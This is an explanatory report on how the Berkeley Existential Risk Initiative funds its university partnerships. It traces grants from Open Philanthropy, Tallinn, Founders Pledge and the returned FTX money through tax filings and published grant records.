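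BERI joined this partnership late. Open Philanthropy first supported the programme, then called the Chicago School of Existential Risk, in June 2022 with $207,000 over 18 months. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago* (2023) records another $285,000 in May 2023, and Open Philanthropy gave a further $301,800 in June 2024. These grants, which total almost $794,000, went only to the university.

In May 2025 Open Philanthropy split its support between the University of Chicago and BERI for the first time. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago* (2025) lists $380,800 for the two grants together and $244,728 for the university. BERI's share is not published, but subtraction gives $136,072. Good Ventures also notes that the amount changed in August 2025, and if it updated only one of the two numbers, the figure for BERI would be wrong.

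At the off-campus rate, $136,072 would pay about 14 fellows, but BERI may have spent it on something else, such as housing, speakers or travel. XLab had already run for three years on grants to the university, so it could operate without BERI. The split may mean that some costs were awkward to pay through Chicago, or just that Open Philanthropy wanted part of the money to be easier to spend. SFF's 2026 grant for XLab also went through BERI.

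## Smaller labs, individual academics and BERI's general support

Most of BERI's university partners are smaller than the Chicago laboratory, and many have no known grant in their own name. From 2020 to 2023, BERI held a yearly open call through which such groups and individual academics could apply for its help. BERI also raised general support, which could help pay for its work with them.

### The open calls

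BERI published the calls on 6 May 2020, 29 April 2021, 17 May 2022 and 14 July 2023, according to Bernath's posting history on the EA Forum, under the username sawyer. Before the first call, BERI had worked with groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. From 2021, applicants had roughly six or seven weeks to apply.

The first three calls were open to research groups and individual researchers with a university affiliation who worked on "longtermist" projects, meaning those that aim to improve the far future. The fourth, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* (elizabethcooper and sawyer, 2023), dropped that word and invited academics whose research fitted BERI's mission. That mission is also about humanity's long-term prospects, so the change probably let in few new subjects, but it allowed a computer scientist working on AI safety to apply without adopting a label from the effective altruism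 movement.

Winners became eligible for BERI's usual free services but did not win a fixed sum of money.

### How small the trials were

The 2023 call was the first in which BERI described the winners as "trial" collaborators. According to BERI's tax filings, the trials are like the main collaborations but smaller, more exploratory and open to a wider variety of groups. The filings, which Siviq republishes on its website, also show what BERI spent on each programme.

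| Programme | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main university collaborations | $2,262,810 | $3,732,201 |
| Trial collaborations | $220,664 | $196,602 |
| MATS | $3,722,621 | $3,219,325 |

About 9% of BERI's spending on university collaborations went to trials in 2023, and 5% in 2024. In 2024 BERI spent $231,045 on pay and benefits for one senior policy analyst, Anthony Barrett, which was more than it spent on all the trials together. A main partner could get full-time specialists, while a trial partner was more likely to get some equipment, a few trips or a short contract.

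Trial partners received little of this as cash. Grants made up $10,010 of the 2023 spending and $54,600 of the 2024 spending. Main collaborations included larger transfers. In 2024 BERI granted $250,000 each to Stanford University and the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. Each grant was larger than the total BERI reported in grants for trials, or for MATS apart from its transfer to MATS Research, so at least $500,000 of that year's spending on main collaborations went to other organisations rather than on BERI's own services.

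BERI says its main partners are at Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, Massachusetts Amherst, Stanford and Princeton. It does not name its trial partners in its filings or show which groups came through a call. Some trials may have become main collaborations, which would help explain why spending on trials fell in 2024 while spending on main collaborations rose by 65%.

### From 14 groups to more than 115

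BERI had 14 university collaborations when it surveyed its partners in January 2022. Two years later it was working with 37 university groups. In 2023 it took on twice as many new collaborators as in any earlier year, and its full-time core staff grew from one person to two.

The newer counts are harder to compare. BERI's home page gives 150 but also, further down, over 115 and, apparently from an older version of the text, over 105. These counts include fellowship programmes, policy initiatives and research hubs as well as university laboratories, and BERI's work now extends to fiscally sponsored projects. The page describes the 115 as groups and projects that BERI has supported, which could include some that have ended, but Cooper described the same number as active.

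The growth from 14 to 37 is therefore the safest measure, because both numbers count current university partners. BERI's university work did not necessarily triple again by 2026.

### Individual academics with their own donors

BERI held money earmarked for a few professors. The clearest case is David Krueger, an AI safety researcher whose group was then at Cambridge. Good Ventures lists Open Philanthropy's April 2022 grant for the collaboration as $40,000, but Open Philanthropy lists it as $140,050 after an update in August 2023. Even after this increase, the grant was much smaller than the $1 million that Tallinn gave Krueger's group through Cambridge in America.

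Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT studies how people and AI systems interact, for example when a system learns what someone values or recommends things to them. It got less support, $30,000 over three years according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative Algorithmic Alignment Group*. That $10,000 a year could pay for software or a little contract work, but not for a researcher.

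Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity group, also at MIT, received much more, $451,571, which Open Philanthropy describes as the sum of four grants over two years. The $100,000 that the Longterm Wiki dates to March 2022 may be one of the four, so adding it to the total could double-count it.

Krueger's grant raises Open Philanthropy's earmarked total for university groups, excluding CHAI and MATS, from roughly $2.7 million to $2.8 million. If the $100,000 for Esvelt is a duplicate, the total is about $2.7 million.

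Another small partner, "ALL", appears only in the tax records of Founders Pledge, which gave BERI $318,000 in 2022 for its collaborations with CHAI and ALL. The name probably refers to the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, since that university is one of BERI's main partners. The records do not show how much of the money was for ALL.

### Who paid for the rest

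A partner without a donor depends on BERI's less restricted money. The table shows the known gifts of general support since 2020 and one grant for the university collaboration programme as a whole.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $150,000 | General support, to establish new collaborations |
| Late 2020 | Tallinn | $247,000 | General support |
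| Possibly November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | General support |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $70,000 | A larger 2024 cohort |
| 2024 | Tallinn | $126,000 | General support |
| 2026 | Tallinn | $221,000 | General support |
| 2026 | Moskovitz | $328,000 | General support |

Good Ventures dates the first grant to four months before the first open call, so the grant may well have helped BERI take on the groups that applied. The date of the $100,000 grant is less certain. Open Philanthropy says only that it came after its January 2020 support. Another Open Philanthropy page mentions support for BERI in November 2022, but that could equally refer to the large MATS grant of the same month.

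The $70,000 grant has the closest link to the open calls. Open Philanthropy gave it so that BERI could take on more partners in 2024, and describes what successful applicants would get in almost the same words as the 2023 call. It was more than a third of what BERI spent on all its trials in 2024, yet spending on trials fell that year. The fall does not show that the grant failed, because BERI could have accepted more groups that each needed less, or kept some of the money for later.

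These gifts total about $1.24 million, of which Tallinn gave $594,000, Moskovitz $328,000 and Open Philanthropy $320,000. Moskovitz's and Open Philanthropy's money comes from the same fortune and adds up to $648,000, slightly more than Tallinn gave. The totals are minimums, because SFF also ran rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2025 that may have included BERI.

BERI has little general support. Donors had restricted about 89% of its net assets at the end of 2023 ($5.4 million of $6.1 million) and 79% a year later. BERI's management and general expenses in 2024 were $413,157, so Tallinn's $126,000 would have covered less than a third of them. Earmarked grants can also help pay these costs, as Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant for CHAI did. Without general support or help from earmarked grants, BERI could not offer free services to a professor who brings no money.

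Besides donations, BERI earned $279,826 from "program services" in 2023 and $673,250 in 2024, almost 12% of that year's revenue. Its filings do not identify the payers, but someone other than a donor may have covered some of the costs.

### Named partners in SFF's 2024 round

Tallinn also supported two named partners through BERI in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $219,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab and $66,000 for the "BERI-DMIP Collaboration". The fund does not explain what DMIP stands for, but the label follows the pattern of BERI-FHI and BERI-CSER, so DMIP is probably a university group. The Oxford lab is listed under its own name, so it could be either a university collaboration or a sponsored project.

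The Main track's recommenders put $81,000 towards the Oxford lab and $22,000 towards DMIP, but nothing towards BERI's general support. Evidently some of them were willing to fund a group they liked through BERI, but not to let BERI choose how to spend the money.

Most of the university groups in that round did not need BERI to receive grants. Tallinn's recommended grants included about $1.23 million payable to universities or their foundations, more than four times the $285,000 for BERI's two named partners. Among them were $326,000 for an AI governance laboratory at Brown and $365,000 for the Berkeley professor Emma Pierson. Paying a university directly remained an ordinary choice for Tallinn, as it did for Open Philanthropy at Oxford.

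### The donor totals of July 2022

On 20 July 2022 Bernath, BERI's former director, added a breakdown of all its donations to its EA Forum wiki entry: over $7 million from Tallinn, over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $1.6 million from SFF, $100,000 from the Future Fund and about $5 million from others. The total is about $17 million, of which 41% came from Tallinn and 19% from Open Philanthropy.

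The SFF figure probably includes money that the list also counts under Tallinn. An earlier version of the entry credited the fund with nearly $250,000 and cited the announcement of SFF's late 2020 round. That announcement lists only one gift to BERI, the $247,000 in general support, and names Tallinn as the donor.

The wiki's entry on Stanford's initiative, SERI, has the same problem. It attributes $125,000 to SFF, but SFF's announcement lists $69,000 from Tallinn and $56,000 from McCaleb, both payable to Stanford University. BERI did not receive this money, so it does not reduce Open Philanthropy's 64% share of the funding for BERI's partnership with SERI.

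If all of the $1.6 million for BERI is a duplicate, the donors' total falls to $15.4 million and Open Philanthropy's share rises to 21%. Either way, Open Philanthropy gave about a fifth of BERI's money up to that date.

Open Philanthropy gave about a fifth of the $17 million, but that isn't necessarily its share of the funding for BERI's partnerships beyond CHAI, because the total also covers other work. About $5 million of Tallinn's money was for the old programme of grants to other organisations. Excluding it raises Open Philanthropy's share to a little over a quarter. But Open Philanthropy's own total presumably includes about $1.2 million for the first two rounds of MATS, and excluding that as well brings its share back to about 19%. This figure still includes both donors' support for CHAI.

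After July 2022, Open Philanthropy gave BERI another $5.1 million for MATS alone. Open Philanthropy would therefore have a much larger share in a breakdown of BERI's donors today, but that wouldn't necessarily mean it had paid more towards the university groups.

### Returning the FTX money

The Future Fund was a grantmaker funded by the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. When a company goes bankrupt, its administrators may try to recover earlier gifts to repay its creditors. On the day of the filing, Bernath asked on the EA Forum when recipients of FTX grants should voluntarily return the money.

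BERI later reached a settlement and returned all the FTX money, as Cooper announced in February 2024 in *BERI Returns All FTX Funds*. Only the $100,000 that Bernath recorded in July 2022 can be confidently tied to the Future Fund.

The amount returned may have been larger. In its 2023 tax filing, republished by Siviq, BERI reported $389,745 as "return of grant funds". BERI records expenses when it incurs them, not when it pays them, so it could have entered an FTX settlement in its 2023 accounts and announced it the following February. FTX's donors could also have given more after July 2022. But the filing doesn't name the recipient, so the $389,745 may have been unspent money that BERI returned to somebody else.

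FTX ended up paying for none of BERI's work, whatever the size of its gift. The gift is part of the history of BERI's income, but it shouldn't be counted when working out who paid for the partnerships.

### What tax filings hide and reveal

BERI withholds its contributors' names in the public version of its tax filing, but filings by the organisations that gave the money identify some of them. Grantable, a website that compiles such filings, lists $19.6 million in gifts to BERI from nine organisations between 2020 and 2024. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave the most, $12.9 million, including the $4,807,310 from 2023.

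The foundation listed "Public Safety" as the purpose of all five of its gifts. The National Philanthropic Trust, another sponsor of donor-advised funds, described its gifts to BERI as "human services" in 2022 and 2023 and as "education" in 2024. These labels are too broad to link the money to a laboratory.

Good Ventures appears under its own name for only $307,000, but Open Philanthropy's MATS grants through BERI totaled over $6.3 million, so much of that money must have reached BERI under another name.

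Founders Pledge's 2021 filing gives a single amount of $1,596,000 for six purposes. Five match gifts that SFF attributed to Tallinn in 2021. The sixth, a programme for machine learning research engineers, does not, but the amount left after subtracting those five gifts equals his general support from late 2020.

| Purpose in Founders Pledge's filing | Matching gift from Tallinn |
|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | $478,000 |
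| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | $333,000 |
| Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart | $253,000 |
| BERI-CHAI collaboration | $248,000 |
| Machine learning research engineers | $247,000 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | $37,000 |
| Total | $1,596,000 |

The 2024 figures also match. SFF recommended that Tallinn give $411,000 through BERI that year, of which BERI and its two partners had already received $40,000 in early payments called speculation grants. The remaining $371,000 equals the amount Founders Pledge gave BERI in 2024.

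Founders Pledge does not name Tallinn in these entries, but two exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Adding Founders Pledge's gifts for those years to the ones SFF lists would count nearly $2 million twice. The match also suggests that Tallinn's 2020 "general support" was partly or wholly for engineers, and so less flexible than the label implies.

Its gifts of $318,000 in 2022 and $881,000 in 2023 may also have come from Tallinn, though no matching list of his gifts confirms this. If they did, he helped pay for the AI standards work at Berkeley, which the 2023 gift supported alongside CHAI and MATS London. The source of a smaller gift for Cambridge is also unclear. In 2020, Founders Pledge gave BERI $20,000 for its CSER collaboration, the same amount that SFF had listed from Tallinn for CSER through Cambridge in America. Either Tallinn sent that money through Founders Pledge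 instead, or someone made a second gift of the same size.

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's $4,807,310 is a weaker clue. Open Philanthropy's two MATS grants in 2023 total $3,070,310, and subtracting them leaves exactly $1,737,000. Such a round remainder suggests that the foundation passed along both grants. The filing does not mention MATS, so this is not proof, and the remaining money could have come from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn or other donors. Even if the foundation did pass along both grants, that money went to MATS and did not add to Open Philanthropy's support for the smaller university groups.
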